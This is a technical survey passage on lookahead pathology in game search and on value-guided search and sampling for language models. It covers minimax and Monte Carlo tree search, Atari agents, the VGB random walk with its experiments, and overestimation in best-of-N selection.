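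Pearl showed that in a class of games with independent values, the evaluation function's error must fall by more than half with each additional level to avoid pathology. The example with eight continuations requires an even larger drop. To keep the false-alarm rate of a dead branch at 5 percent, the guide could mislabel only 0.64 percent of dead states one step later, so its error rate would have to fall to about an eighth.

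Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, traced the effect to positions where every move loses. Suppose each position has two moves and the evaluation function is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently. Where both moves win, a search one level deeper is wrong only if both evaluations are wrong, which happens 1 percent of the time. Where one move wins and the other loses, it is wrong 9 percent of the time. But where both moves lose, one wrong evaluation is enough to make the position look like a win, so the error rate rises to 19 percent. Any game that either side can win contains such positions, so Zuckerman and colleagues expect every interesting game to have regions where deeper search is harmful. In text generation, the dead states correspond to these positions.

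Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought the various explanations together with simulations and experiments on real games. They found that pathology is most likely when there are many options per move, when nearby positions have dissimilar values, and when the evaluation function has few distinct values, because a coarse function produces more ties as search deepens. By this last criterion, the labels "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" that Yao and colleagues used in the Game of 24 are riskier than a score between 0 and 1.

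### Does it happen in real games?

Chess programs seemed to contradict the theory. *Minimaxing* (Kaindl, 1988) cites an experiment by Ken Thompson in which versions of the program BELLE played one another at different search depths. Their ratings rose from 1,091 points at a depth of three half-moves to 2,320 at eight, or about 250 points for each additional half-move. A player rated 250 points above an opponent can expect to score about 81 percent.

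Kaindl concluded that pathology results from unrealistic assumptions, chiefly the assumption that values or errors in neighbouring positions are independent. A chess move changes little on the board, so a player with twice as much material will usually still be ahead a few moves later. Pearl had argued in 1983 that minimax amplifies errors in real games too, but that other processes hide the damage. One such process is the presence of traps, positions where the game ends early and the score is therefore exact. Kaindl replied that traps usually made up less than 0.1 percent of the search trees of one chess program, MERLIN, and that deeper search helped even when it reached no traps.

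Exact information in the middle of the tree can still remove pathology. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, changed the evaluation function for the board-splitting game so that it recognised some forced wins, such as a complete row of winning cells. The new function avoided pathology in every setting where the simple count of winning cells had caused it. Some language-model tasks allow similar checks on partial outputs. In the Game of 24, a short program can try every way of combining 10, 13 and 13 and show that none makes 24, so no false alarm can arise below that position.

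The independence of positions does not fully explain the pathology. In Beal's model, every position is a win or a loss, and the evaluation function mistakes one for the other with a fixed probability. In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek replaced wins and losses with real numbers, and the fixed probability of error with random noise of constant size. The pathology disappeared, even though the model added no dependence between positions beyond what the tree itself creates. Each move can change a position's value by only a limited amount, so positions near an undecided root are also close to undecided. Further down, more positions are clearly won or clearly lost, and noise of the same size seldom turns one into the other. The evaluation function therefore distinguishes wins from losses more accurately at greater depth.

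This argument applies to a guide for language models only if the guide's errors behave similarly. As a chain of reasoning nears its conclusion, the true chances of success move towards 0 or 1, which should make states easier to tell apart. But giving a score of 0.9 to a state that cannot lead to success is an error far larger than ordinary noise. If such errors are common near the end, the benefit disappears.

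Later measurements found pathology in small parts of real games. Zuckerman and colleagues report that in the 2010 study, 5.5 to 9.2 percent of positions in two chess endgames were pathological, although deeper search helped on average in both. The figure was 19.7 percent for the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. In Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits, pathology appeared throughout the game once there were enough options per move. The experimenters had changed the rules to keep the number of options constant, so this result may not hold for the standard game.

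If pathology is local, a program can try to detect it and search less deeply there. *Error Minimizing Minimax*, by Wilson, Parker and Nau, introduced an algorithm that does this, and Zuckerman and colleagues tested it further. The program tracks each score and the probability that it is wrong. In the example with two losing moves, the search result has a 19 percent chance of being wrong and the direct evaluation has a 10 percent chance, so the program keeps the direct evaluation. Where one move wins and one loses, the search result has only a 9 percent chance of being wrong, so the program keeps it.

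The new algorithm made over 20 percent more correct decisions than minimax at depth seven on 5,000 board-splitting games with two options per move and an evaluation function that was wrong 20 percent of the time. It also won more games of modified Kalah at every depth tested. But it assumes that errors are independent, and Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation function that misjudges one position will probably misjudge its successors too. The algorithm also has to examine branches that minimax can skip. To use it with a language-model guide, a developer would first have to estimate the guide's error rates at different depths and how often its errors coincide.

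### When averaging fails

Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores below each option instead of using only the highest, so a single mistakenly high score among 64 continuations has little effect. But *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022; shorter version at ICAPS 2024) found that this search can also get worse with a larger budget.

They used artificial two-player games that they call critical win-loss games. Every position is a win for one of the players. If the player to move is winning, at least one move preserves the win, and each other move has a fixed probability, the critical rate, of giving the opponent a winning position. At a rate of 0 every move preserves the win, and at a rate of 1 only one does. If the player to move is losing, every move loses.

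For each combination of settings, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games with a depth of 50 moves and ran the search with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. To imitate a realistic evaluation function, they drew the scores of winning and losing positions from the distributions of scores that the chess program Stockfish gives without search. They compared how often the search chose a correct first move at each budget.

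At a critical rate of 1, larger search budgets led to worse decisions for every branching factor, source of scores and level of exploration tested. At 0.9, the effect was clearest when there were many options per move and the search spread its visits evenly. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. Minimax also made worse decisions when it searched deeper, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. Monte Carlo tree search showed little of this effect on the classical board-splitting game, though memory limits restricted the tests to small games.

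The average can mislead even when every evaluation is correct. Take a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, and suppose the program is to move in a winning position. Both of the opponent's replies to the program's good move leave the program winning, but only one reply to its bad move does. After two moves, the program is therefore winning in 100 percent of the positions below the good move and 50 percent of those below the bad one. The figures are 50 and 25 percent after three moves, and 75 and 62.5 percent after four. The gap halves with each move and is about three percentage points after six.

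Most positions in a large, evenly explored tree lie near the bottom, so the averages for the two moves become almost equal. The search then has almost no basis for choosing between them, although minimax with the same evaluations would choose correctly at any depth. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant is at least √(N³/(2 log N)) for a budget of *N* iterations. This constant controls how strongly the search favors less-visited branches. With *N* = 100, the bound is about 330, whereas programmers typically use values around 1. In the experiments, constants much lower than the bound were enough to cause the problem.

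Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess to find out whether real games resemble these artificial ones. They used samples of about 20,000 positions and treated Stockfish's deep-search evaluations as the truth. The rate was above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 percent of the positions. Later in the game, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

These figures probably overstate how often a move in chess is a blunder. The method ignores draws and counts a move as losing whenever the evaluation changes sign, so a slightly inferior move in a level position can count as a blunder. Chess programs do improve with more search, so a high critical rate at many positions is evidently not enough to cause pathology in the game as a whole. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether Monte Carlo tree search behaves pathologically in real applications.

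Dilution can also occur without an opponent. In the earlier example with eight continuations per state, a live branch has 64 states two steps in, and one of them is live. The guide will label an average of 6.4 percent of those states promising, against 5 percent in a dead branch. A search needs many samples to detect such a small difference. Language-model search reduces the problem because the generator proposes good continuations more often than random choice would, and because the search gradually directs its visits towards branches with higher averages. A strong exploration setting weakens the second effect.

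### Path-finding without an opponent

Lookahead pathology can occur even in single-agent search, where there is no opponent to model. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* describes a small artificial tree in which the error rate rises from 0.461 at depth one to 0.486 at depth two, even though the heuristic is admissible.

In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko studied the problem on five maps from a commercial computer game. An agent had to walk around obstacles from one square to another. It searched to a fixed depth, moved to the most promising square at the edge of the searched area, and searched again from there. Its heuristic was initially the distance to the goal ignoring obstacles. The agent raised this estimate for squares where search showed it to be too low, which eventually got it out of dead ends.

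The experiment used 1,000 problems, each solved at search depths from 1 to 10. In 92.8 percent of them, at least one increase in depth led to a longer path. This criterion is easy to meet, because each problem has nine chances, and in most cases the path became longer at only one to three of them. Still, such reversals should be rare if deeper search were reliably better.

The maps explained little of this. When Luštrek and Bulitko placed the agent on individual squares and tested only its next move, a deeper search turned a correct move into a wrong one on 3.9 percent of squares. Most of the pathology arose because the agent walked *d* steps after each search to depth *d*, so deeper searches were also less frequent. When it searched before every step instead, the share of problems in which some deeper search produced a longer path fell from 92.8 to 39.8 percent. Paths also became 1.5 to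 2.6 times shorter at depths above one, although the agent examined about ten times as many squares per move at depth ten.

Revising the heuristic also favored shallow search, because an agent that looked less far ahead revisited the same squares more often and so made more use of its corrected estimates. When Luštrek and Bulitko measured errors with the original heuristic instead of the revised one, the share of problems in which some increase in depth raised the error rate fell from 93.7 to 70.4 percent.

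The heuristic's optimism also contributed. A search for the lowest estimated distance tends to find squares whose estimates are much too low, and a deeper search has more squares to choose from. Luštrek and Bulitko tried an artificial heuristic that overestimated distances by as much as the original underestimated them. The share of problems in which some deeper search produced a longer path fell only to 86.2 percent, and severe cases became more common, but the paths were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter. Building this heuristic required the true distances, so the experiment shows what pessimistic estimates could achieve but not how to obtain them. A* would also lose its guarantee of a shortest path with such estimates, because the guarantee requires estimates that are never too high.

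The finding about search frequency is the most relevant to language models. A procedure that looks several steps ahead and then keeps the whole continuation is like the agent that walks *d* steps before it searches again. Keeping only the first step and searching again takes more compute but lets the procedure use later scores to correct the plan.

### Atari agents that play worse with search

The experiment closest to guiding a language model with a learned value function used Atari games. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) took publicly available agents already trained to play at a superhuman level. Each agent is a neural network that estimates the future score for every possible action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers added a search that tried every sequence of one to four actions in an exact copy of the game,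 totaled the points won along the way, and used the same network to score the final states.

The search gave the agent more information but often lowered its scores, sometimes to the level of random play. The drop was largest with one-step search. With it, the agent chose the same action as the original agent in only 18 percent of states in the game Breakout and 1.96 percent in Frostbite.

In one Breakout scene where search fails, the ball is falling to the left of the paddle. Without search, the network correctly ranks moving left highest. One-step search instead uses the network to score the state after each action. The state after moving left gets a low score, which is accurate because the agent is about to lose. The network overestimates the value of the states after moving right, and the search therefore moves right. The trained agent seldom moved right in such situations, so few of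 those states appeared in the network's training.

The network is reliable on states that its own play leads to, but an exhaustive search compares these with states that the network rarely visited in training. Hallak and colleagues found support for this explanation when they compared the network's estimate for each action with the estimate from looking one step ahead. The average discrepancy, known as the Bellman error, was 1.5 times smaller for the agent's preferred actions than for other actions in Breakout and two times smaller in Frostbite. Even if the errors average zero, the highest of several noisy estimates tends to come from the group with larger errors.

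Hallak and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a penalty from every option that does not start with the agent's preferred action. The penalty is γ^d × B, with

B = √(log A) × (δₑ√d − δₒ√(d−1)) − (δₑ − δₒ)/√8,

where *A* is the number of actions, *d* is the search depth, and δₒ and δₑ are the Bellman errors for the preferred action and for the others. If δₒ = 1, δₑ = 2 and d = 2, B is about 1.8 with four actions and about 2.8 with the 18 actions of Frostbite. An unusual action then has to look better by this margin, times γ², before the search will choose it.

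With the correction, search beat the original agents in all the games tested, and deeper search gave higher scores. At depth four, scores had often more than doubled, and in BeamRider they were about five times as high. The uncorrected search did equally well only in Asteroids. The derivation assumes independent, normally distributed errors, and the experimenters also multiplied the penalty by a tuned constant, so the formula alone does not account for the whole gain.

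Training with search avoids the mismatch because the network learns from the states that search visits. Hallak and colleagues trained new agents with search for two days per game. In Asteroids, the average score rose from 2,093 with one-step search to 17,929 with four-step search. Scores rose less consistently with depth in other games, and in Video Pinball a depth of three was better than four.

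The Atari search tried every action, including ones the agent would almost never take, while a language-model search usually samples its candidates from the generator. If the guide learned from the same generator's outputs, most candidates will resemble its training data. The mismatch between candidates and training data returns when a developer pairs the guide with a different generator, or when the search repeatedly selects unusual steps.

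The other difference is that a partial solution to a mathematics problem earns no points, which makes lookahead less useful for text. In Atari, a deeper search collects more points that it knows exactly, and the discount reduces the weight of the network's estimate. Hallak and colleagues give this as the reason the damage was worst at depth one. In a mathematics problem, the search depends entirely on the guide's estimate until it reaches a finished answer.

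### Lookahead in language-model search

Snell, Lee and colleagues tested lookahead with a language model on competition mathematics in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). They modified beam search so that the generator continued each candidate for up to *k* further steps, and a process reward model's score at the end of the continuation became the candidate's score. For the same amount of generated text, this method generally did worse than beam search without lookahead.

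They attributed the result to the extra text that lookahead generates. Looking *k* steps ahead multiplies the text generated per candidate by about *k* + 1, so a budget that covers 64 candidates without lookahead covers only 16 with three steps. The result therefore does not establish lookahead pathology, because lookahead may have improved each decision among the candidates that the search did consider. Separating the effect of depth from the effect of having fewer candidates would require keeping the set of candidates fixed and varying only the depth.

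This design also avoids the main cause of false alarms in the minimax examples. The generator writes only one continuation for each candidate, so the search never takes the best of many scores below a dead state. However, it may dismiss a good candidate because that one continuation goes wrong. Generating eight continuations per candidate and keeping the highest score would reduce this risk but produce more false alarms, and the increase would be larger the more independent the guide's errors are.

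How much a wrong decision matters also depends on whether the search commits to it. Ugadiarov and colleagues describe a search that commits to one step at a time, while AlphaProof keeps its whole tree. In tasks with an exact check, lookahead can also run to finished answers, where the guide's errors no longer matter. If one of those answers passes, the search can return it without choosing another step.

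## Do small scoring errors add up over a long generation?

A search that scores the text after every step may use hundreds of the guide's scores for one long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues studied how errors too small to matter at any single step can build up over that many steps, and how a search can prevent this. They analyzed procedures that draw each step at random, weighted by the guide's score, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring option.

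### Sampling one step at a time

For such a procedure, success means producing outputs with the right probabilities. The target distribution takes the generator's probability for each finished output *y* and multiplies it by the reward r(*y*):

π*(*y*) = π(*y*) × r(*y*) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If r is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the target is the mix of answers that remains after someone discards the generator's wrong ones. A program that samples from it returns only correct answers and keeps the generator's variety. Rewards can also be graded, in which case the true value V(*s*) is the average reward of the completions of *s*.

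True values make it possible to sample from the target without discarding anything. Suppose the generator is equally likely to continue a partial output in two ways, with chances of success of 0.5 and 0.1. Out of 100 attempts, 50 take the first continuation and 25 of them succeed, while 50 take the other and 5 succeed. The first continuation therefore accounts for 25 of the 30 successes, or 83 percent. In general, the target gives step *a* the probability

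π(*a* | *s*) × V(*s*, *a*) / V(*s*).

A program that draws every step in proportion to the generator's probability times the true value of the result reproduces the target exactly.

Guiding each step with a value function can take exponentially less computation than rejecting whole outputs. Suppose the generator writes *H* letters, each of them a, b or c with equal probability, and an output is correct if it contains no c, which happens with probability (2/3)^H. At 100 letters, rejecting whole outputs takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts on average. A program guided by the true values never picks c, so it finishes in 100 steps. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that methods which see only the rewards of finished outputs cannot, in general, avoid needing exponentially many attempts.

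### What a 10 percent error does

Rohatgi and colleagues consider a guide that overrates partial outputs ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε and scores all others correctly. With the same three letters and ε = 0.1, *a* and *b* get weights of 1.1 and 1, so the program writes *a* 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

Over 400 letters, the average number of a's rises from 200 to 209.5. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 10. The probability that an output has at least 205 a's is 33 percent under the target and 69 percent under guided sampling. No other set of outputs has a larger gap in probability, so this gap, about 0.37, is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common.

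At 10,000 letters, the surplus is 238 a's and the count varies by chance by only about 50, so the distance is 0.98. The surplus grows in proportion to *H* and the chance variation in proportion to √H, so the distance grows roughly as ε√H until it approaches 1. The guide's error would have to be ten times smaller to keep the distance constant on outputs 100 times as long.

Individual outputs can lose far more probability. A string of 10,000 letters with equal numbers of a and b is about 85,000 times less likely under guided sampling than under the target distribution.

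The guide still gives a score of zero to every output that contains a c, so all the outputs are correct. The scoring errors don't harm a user who needs only one correct string, but a user who wants varied test cases for a program gets a skewed set.

### A guide that is one step late

Accumulated errors can also reduce the reward itself. In another example, the generator writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and the reward favors ones so that 73 percent of the digits in the target are ones. The guide scores each partial output with the true value of the text without its last digit. Its scores are always within a factor of two of the truth, but the two possible next digits always get the same score. The program therefore still picks zeros and ones with equal probability, as it would without a guide, and half its digits are ones.

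All continuations score low after a 0 and high after a 1, but these scores come one step too late. A program that only moves forward has already written the digit and cannot change it.

Real guides can catch mistakes late because a mistake is often easier to recognise once its consequences have been written. Rohatgi and colleagues had a language model write a sentence without the letter e, guided by a rule that checks only whether an e has appeared so far. One output contains "hamburgars", because the rule allowed the start of the word and then blocked the e needed to spell it correctly.

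They also designed a task in which detecting errors late leads to fewer correct outputs. The digits come in groups of four or five. The generator picks all but the last digit of a group at random, and the last digit is 0 if the others contain an even number of ones and 1 if they contain an odd number. An output is correct only if every group ends in 0. The last random digit determines whether the group will end in 0, but to score it a guide has to compute whether the number of ones is even, which neural networks learn slowly. One step later, the guide only has to read a single digit. If the guide has learned only to read that final digit, a forward-only program gets each group right half the time, so with ten groups it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts.

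### Stepping back

As a remedy, Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a random walk on the tree of partial outputs that can delete steps as well as add them. At a partial output *s*, it gives each possible next step *a* the weight π(*a* | *s*) × V̂(*s*, *a*), as before, and gives deleting the last step the weight V̂(*s*). It then picks one of these options with probability proportional to its weight and repeats from the new position. In the version their theorems cover, the walk also stays where it is half the time.

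With a perfect guide, the weights of all the next steps add up to V(*s*), which is also the weight of deletion, so the walk is equally likely to go forward or back. With the late guide, moving on from a 0 has a weight of 0.54 and deleting it has a weight of 1, so the walk deletes the 0 with a probability of 65 percent. It deletes a 1 with a probability of 41 percent, so the late scores now affect which digits the walk keeps.

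In the three-letter example, the walk still adds *a* too often, but it also deletes *a* too often, because the same inflated score appears in the weight for deletion, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each link between a partial output and a one-step extension has a weight equal to the generator's probability of writing the longer text times the guide's score for it. VGB follows a link with probability proportional to its weight, so in the long run it spends time at each position in proportion to the total weight of the links there. A finished output has only one link, with weight π(*y*) × V̂(*y*). If an exact check supplies the score of finished outputs, this weight is π(*y*) × r(*y*), which is the target.

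The guide's scores for partial outputs do not appear in that last expression, so errors in those scores do not affect which finished outputs the walk favors in the end, though they do affect how long the walk takes.

The price is time. A walk that goes forward and back with equal probability needs about H² steps to cover a distance of *H*. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every score for a partial output is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, and an exact check scores the finished ones, about

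H² × (1 + ε)⁴

steps bring the distribution of finished outputs as close to the target as desired, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The walk may be in the middle of the tree when the steps run out. Its chance of being at a finished output is at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so a user may have to run it about *H* times, for a total of about H³ steps. Making the walk linger at finished outputs reduces the total to about H².

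The proof uses the assumption on the scores to show that the total weight of all the links below a partial output is at most H(1 + ε)² times the weight of the link leading back out of it, so the walk cannot spend too long in any one branch.

The guide's error multiplies the bound on the number of steps by a factor that does not grow with the length of the generation. The factor is about 1.5 if the guide is off by 10 percent and 16 if it is off by a factor of two. A guide trained on a small model's endings might score a position at 0.3 when the large generator is almost certain to succeed from there. Errors of that size would multiply the bound by about 120.

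Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced the original version of this walk in 1989. They wanted to draw random solutions to constraint problems, such as settings of variables that make a logical formula true. Instead of a guide, they used approximate counts of the solutions that remain once some variables are fixed. Earlier methods fixed one variable after another without going back, and the errors in the counts multiplied. VGB extends the walk from uniform choices and yes-or-no rewards to any generator and any nonnegative reward. VGB is itself a special case of what *Caterpillar of Thoughts* calls a Markov chain with rewinding.

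Without an exact check, no method can be sure of reaching the target, because the guide then also defines what counts as a good answer. VGB still keeps errors from adding up. If the scores of finished outputs are within 10 percent of the true rewards, every output's probability ends up within a factor of 1.21 of its target, at any length. For tasks with right and wrong answers, however, this condition is almost as demanding as an exact check, because a wrong answer has a reward of 0 and its score must therefore be exactly 0.

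The same problem affects partial outputs. The theorem requires a score of exactly 0 for every dead end, just as the A* theorems require the heuristic to detect every dead end. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that guides in the digit-group task can violate this assumption. VGB still found correct outputs faster than forward-only sampling while the guide had learned the easy positions but not the hard ones, and its advantage grew with the number of groups.

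### Which kinds of accuracy are enough

A learned guide is unlikely to be within a fixed factor of the true value everywhere, so Rohatgi and colleagues also analysed guides that are accurate on average. At each length, they average the ratios V̂/V and V/V̂ over partial outputs drawn from the target, and require both averages to be at most 1 + ε. A guide can meet this condition and still be badly wrong in some branches, where the walk may spend a very long time.

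The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Except for outputs that together hold a share δ of the target's probability, VGB produces each output with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its target probability. The possible shortfall grows in proportion to *H*, whereas with forward-only sampling it grows exponentially in both earlier examples. A user who can evaluate the reward can then draw a number of outputs proportional to *H*, keep the best one, and get nearly the target's average reward. The theorem requires VGB to run for about H⁵ steps, which is 10 billion for an output of 100 steps, before counting the other factors. It therefore shows that the build-up can be avoided under weaker assumptions, but not that a practical number of steps is enough.

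A guide can be accurate by several more familiar measures and still not make an efficient search possible by any method. One such measure is additive error, the difference between the score and the true value. Suppose only one string of 40 binary digits is correct, and the true value of a partial string is the chance of completing it correctly at random. After the first 20 correct digits, that chance is about one in a million. A guide that scores everything at 0 for the first 20 digits and is perfect afterwards is therefore never off by more than a millionth. But the search has to find those 20 digits among about a million possibilities with no guidance.

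Training by regression controls the absolute error in the scores, so a value function can have a low training loss and still be useless as a guide on hard problems. If the generator solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the true value at the start is 0.001, and an error of 0.01 is ten times that. Rohatgi and colleagues offer a partial fix, which is to add a constant to every score when the errors are small relative to the generator's overall success rate on the problem. If that rate is 20 percent and no score is off by more than 0.02, adding 0.02 to every score satisfies the average-case condition with ε = 0.2. This fix requires an estimate of the success rate.

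A small error averaged over the generator's outputs instead of the target's is also insufficient, although training data usually come from the generator. In their counterexample, every rewarded output starts with a long run of zeros that the generator almost never writes. The guide's scores carry no information about what should follow the zeros, but its average error stays small because the average includes almost no such cases. A small mean squared error in the logarithm of the score is not enough either, even when it holds under both distributions. For every method without access to the true rewards, they construct a case in which at least a quarter of the target's probability belongs to outputs that the method produces too rarely by a factor of more than 2^(H−3).

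Stepping back is unnecessary if the guide is consistent, meaning that its score for each partial output equals the average of its scores one step later, weighted by the generator's probabilities. A consistent guide is the exact value function for the reward given by its scores on finished outputs, so forward-only sampling reproduces the target for that reward exactly. If the guide's scores are also within a factor κ of the true values, the distance from the real target is at most √(2 log κ), whatever the length. For κ = 1.01, that is 0.14. The corresponding bound for an inconsistent guide is *H* times as large.

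The guide in the three-letter example is inconsistent because, after the letter b, its scores one step later average 5 percent more than its current score. This gap recurs at every step. A developer can enforce consistency by training a second language model to write good outputs and using the ratio of its probabilities to the generator's as the score. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why earlier experiments found such guides more effective for choosing single tokens.

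The average has to use the probabilities of the generator being guided, so a weak guide built as a ratio between two small models is consistent for the small model but generally not for a large one. Consistency also does not make the implied reward correct. If the reward favors long answers, a consistent guide will reliably lead the generator to write answers that are too long.

### Experiments with brackets, code and Sudoku

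The main experiment used strings of 32 brackets, round and square, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings made up mostly of square brackets, then had it complete a string that began with 16 round brackets. The guide was a set of small neural networks, one for each length, trained on 10,000 completions. The search had no exact check available. The table gives results for 3,000 completions per method.

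| Method | Average steps | Correct (%) | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 17 | 2.8 | 43 |
| Forward-only guided sampling | 17 | 58.0 | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4 | 120 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5 | 18 |

VGB corrected most of the failures of forward-only sampling without losing variety. Always taking the best of eight candidates was slightly more accurate and took about a third as many steps as VGB, but it produced only 18 different correct completions. Adding momentum, which makes the walk tend to keep its direction instead of choosing again at every step, eliminated most of VGB's steps in this test. But in a separate test of how closely the outputs matched the target, momentum removed VGB's advantage over forward-only sampling.

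The mistakes occurred early. For one prefix, they most often fell on the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of the 17 tokens, and the guide's average score dropped soon afterwards. Backtracking helps when a guide detects mistakes late, as this one did.

The table also shows that VGB is inefficient if the user has an exact check and wants only one correct string. VGB takes about 420 steps per correct string, while repeating forward-only sampling until an output passes would take about 29. When the experimenters supplied an exact check on this prefix and 11 others, VGB's outputs were closer to the target than those of forward-only sampling on all 12. VGB took fewer steps than rejecting whole outputs on 10 of them, but the saving was usually less than half. At this length, the exponential growth in the number of steps rejection needs is barely visible.

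The gains were smaller in a programming task. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, wrote test cases of up to 32 tokens for a simple Python function, with an exact check at the end. VGB matched the target's distribution of test-case lengths better than forward-only sampling, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, a gap of about two standard errors. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the test cases and on the share of test cases that were distinct (37.4 and 37.0 percent). In a separate comparison, VGB produced valid test cases more often, but this advantage disappeared when the guide's input was the generator's internal state at only the latest token instead of an average over all the tokens so far.

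All these outputs are much shorter than a 16,000-token chain of reasoning, for which *H*² would be about 256 million single-token steps. Using blocks of several thousand tokens as steps would reduce *H* to a handful, but deleting a step would then discard thousands of tokens. The experiments also stop each walk at the first finished output instead of running it for the number of steps in the theorem, which can bias the results.

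VGB can correct an early mistake only by deleting everything after it. Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026), in *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, removed this restriction by using generators that fill in positions in any order and can therefore erase any position. They prove a similar guarantee, again with a number of steps that grows as the square of the length. They also show that momentum reduces the time to the first finished output from about *H*² steps to about *H*, provided the guide's relative error is at most about 1/*H*.

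The Sudoku guide checks only whether the grid already breaks a rule, so it misses grids that break no rule but can no longer be completed. The generator alone solved 92.9 percent of the puzzles, and forward-only guidance lowered this to 86.9 percent. The walk solved 92.0 percent without momentum and all of them with it. Another experiment paired a guide of 3.2 million parameters with a generator of 92 million to design drug-like molecules. The goal was a score in the top 5 percent of the generator's usual range. With a budget equivalent to 16 complete attempts, forward-only guidance reached this goal 39.1 percent of the time, and best-of-16 with the true score reached it 41.0 percent of the time. With the same budget, the walk reached it 61.3 percent of the time without momentum and 90.6 percent with it.

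### When any correct answer will do

Most users of mathematical or coding models need only a correct answer, not a faithful sample from the target. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the theory also predicts how often a search finds a correct answer. They studied particle filtering, which extends many partial outputs in parallel and repeatedly copies those with good scores and drops others. Their upper bound on the number of parallel outputs needed for an accurate sample grows as H², where H is the output length. They also prove that the number must grow somewhat with length for any such method that chooses what to keep without using later scores, even if every score is within a constant factor of the truth. This lower bound grows so slowly that it is still about one output at 10,000 steps, so it matters more for theory than for practice.

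In a controlled test with 64-token short stories, the outputs were further from the target when the guide's preferences were further from the true values, as the theory predicts. The relationship often reversed on ten problems from Math500, a set of competition problems. When Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the guide distinguished good partial solutions from bad ones, the settings that took the guide further from the target often led to more correct answers.

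They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also eliminate some kinds of correct solution. That distorts the distribution but does no harm if one correct solution survives. The guide in this experiment had 7 billion parameters and the generator only about 1 billion, so the guide may have been accurate enough to justify sharper scores. If a weaker guide's scores were sharpened, it would also be more likely to remove correct solutions.

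## Why can scoring more candidates lower the quality of the result?

Best-of-*N* returns the candidate with the highest score, and the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates the candidate's quality. Suppose the true quality of the generator's outputs and the guide's error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then scores about 5.6 above the average output. True quality accounts for about 1.1 of this, and error for the other 4.5.

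### The arithmetic of choosing a maximum

Each score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent, so their variances add. The scores therefore have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. Let m(*N*) be the average of the highest of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 2.51 for *N* = 100 and grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*). With 100 candidates, the winning score therefore averages about 2.51 × 2.24 ≈ 5.6.

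Quality supplies one fifth of the variance in the scores. With normal distributions it also supplies, on average, one fifth of any particular score. If *q* is the standard deviation of quality and *e* that of the error, an output that scores *s* above average has an expected quality of

s × q² / (q² + e²).

Putting in the winning score gives the expected quality of the chosen candidate:

m(N) × q² / √(q² + e²).

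In the example, the expected gain is 0.69 for 10 candidates, 1.12 for 100 and 1.45 for 1,000. A perfect guide would gain 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24. The noisy guide achieves 45 percent of the perfect guide's gain at every *N*, so more candidates still help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same formula to show that independent normal noise cannot by itself make quality fall as scores rise.

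Researchers in several fields have described this gap between the winner's score and its quality, which is called overestimation bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. They recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. In the example, this means dividing every score by five, so the winner's score no longer overestimates its quality on average, but the same candidate still ranks first. The adjustment changes the ranking only if the guide's errors are larger for some outputs than for others.

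In machine learning, *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* traces the idea to a 1993 paper on Q-learning by Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz. Q-learning trains a value function partly on its own highest estimates, so the bias enters the training data. The √(log A) term in the penalty that Hallak and colleagues applied to Atari search comes from the same bias.

### What makes quality fall

Quality can fall only if at least one assumption of the example is false. The errors may, for instance, have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a guide scores 999 outputs in 1,000 exactly right and adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 to the score of the remaining one, whatever its quality. With 100 candidates, the chance that none has a faulty score is 90 percent, and the winner's average quality is about 2.3. With 1,000 candidates,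 that chance drops to 37 percent and the average to 1.2. With 10,000, the winner almost always has a faulty score and is no better on average than a random output.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. They considered outputs that score above a threshold. This approximates best-of-*N* selection, with a higher threshold corresponding to a larger *N*. If the score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of these outputs returns to the generator's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough, as in a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

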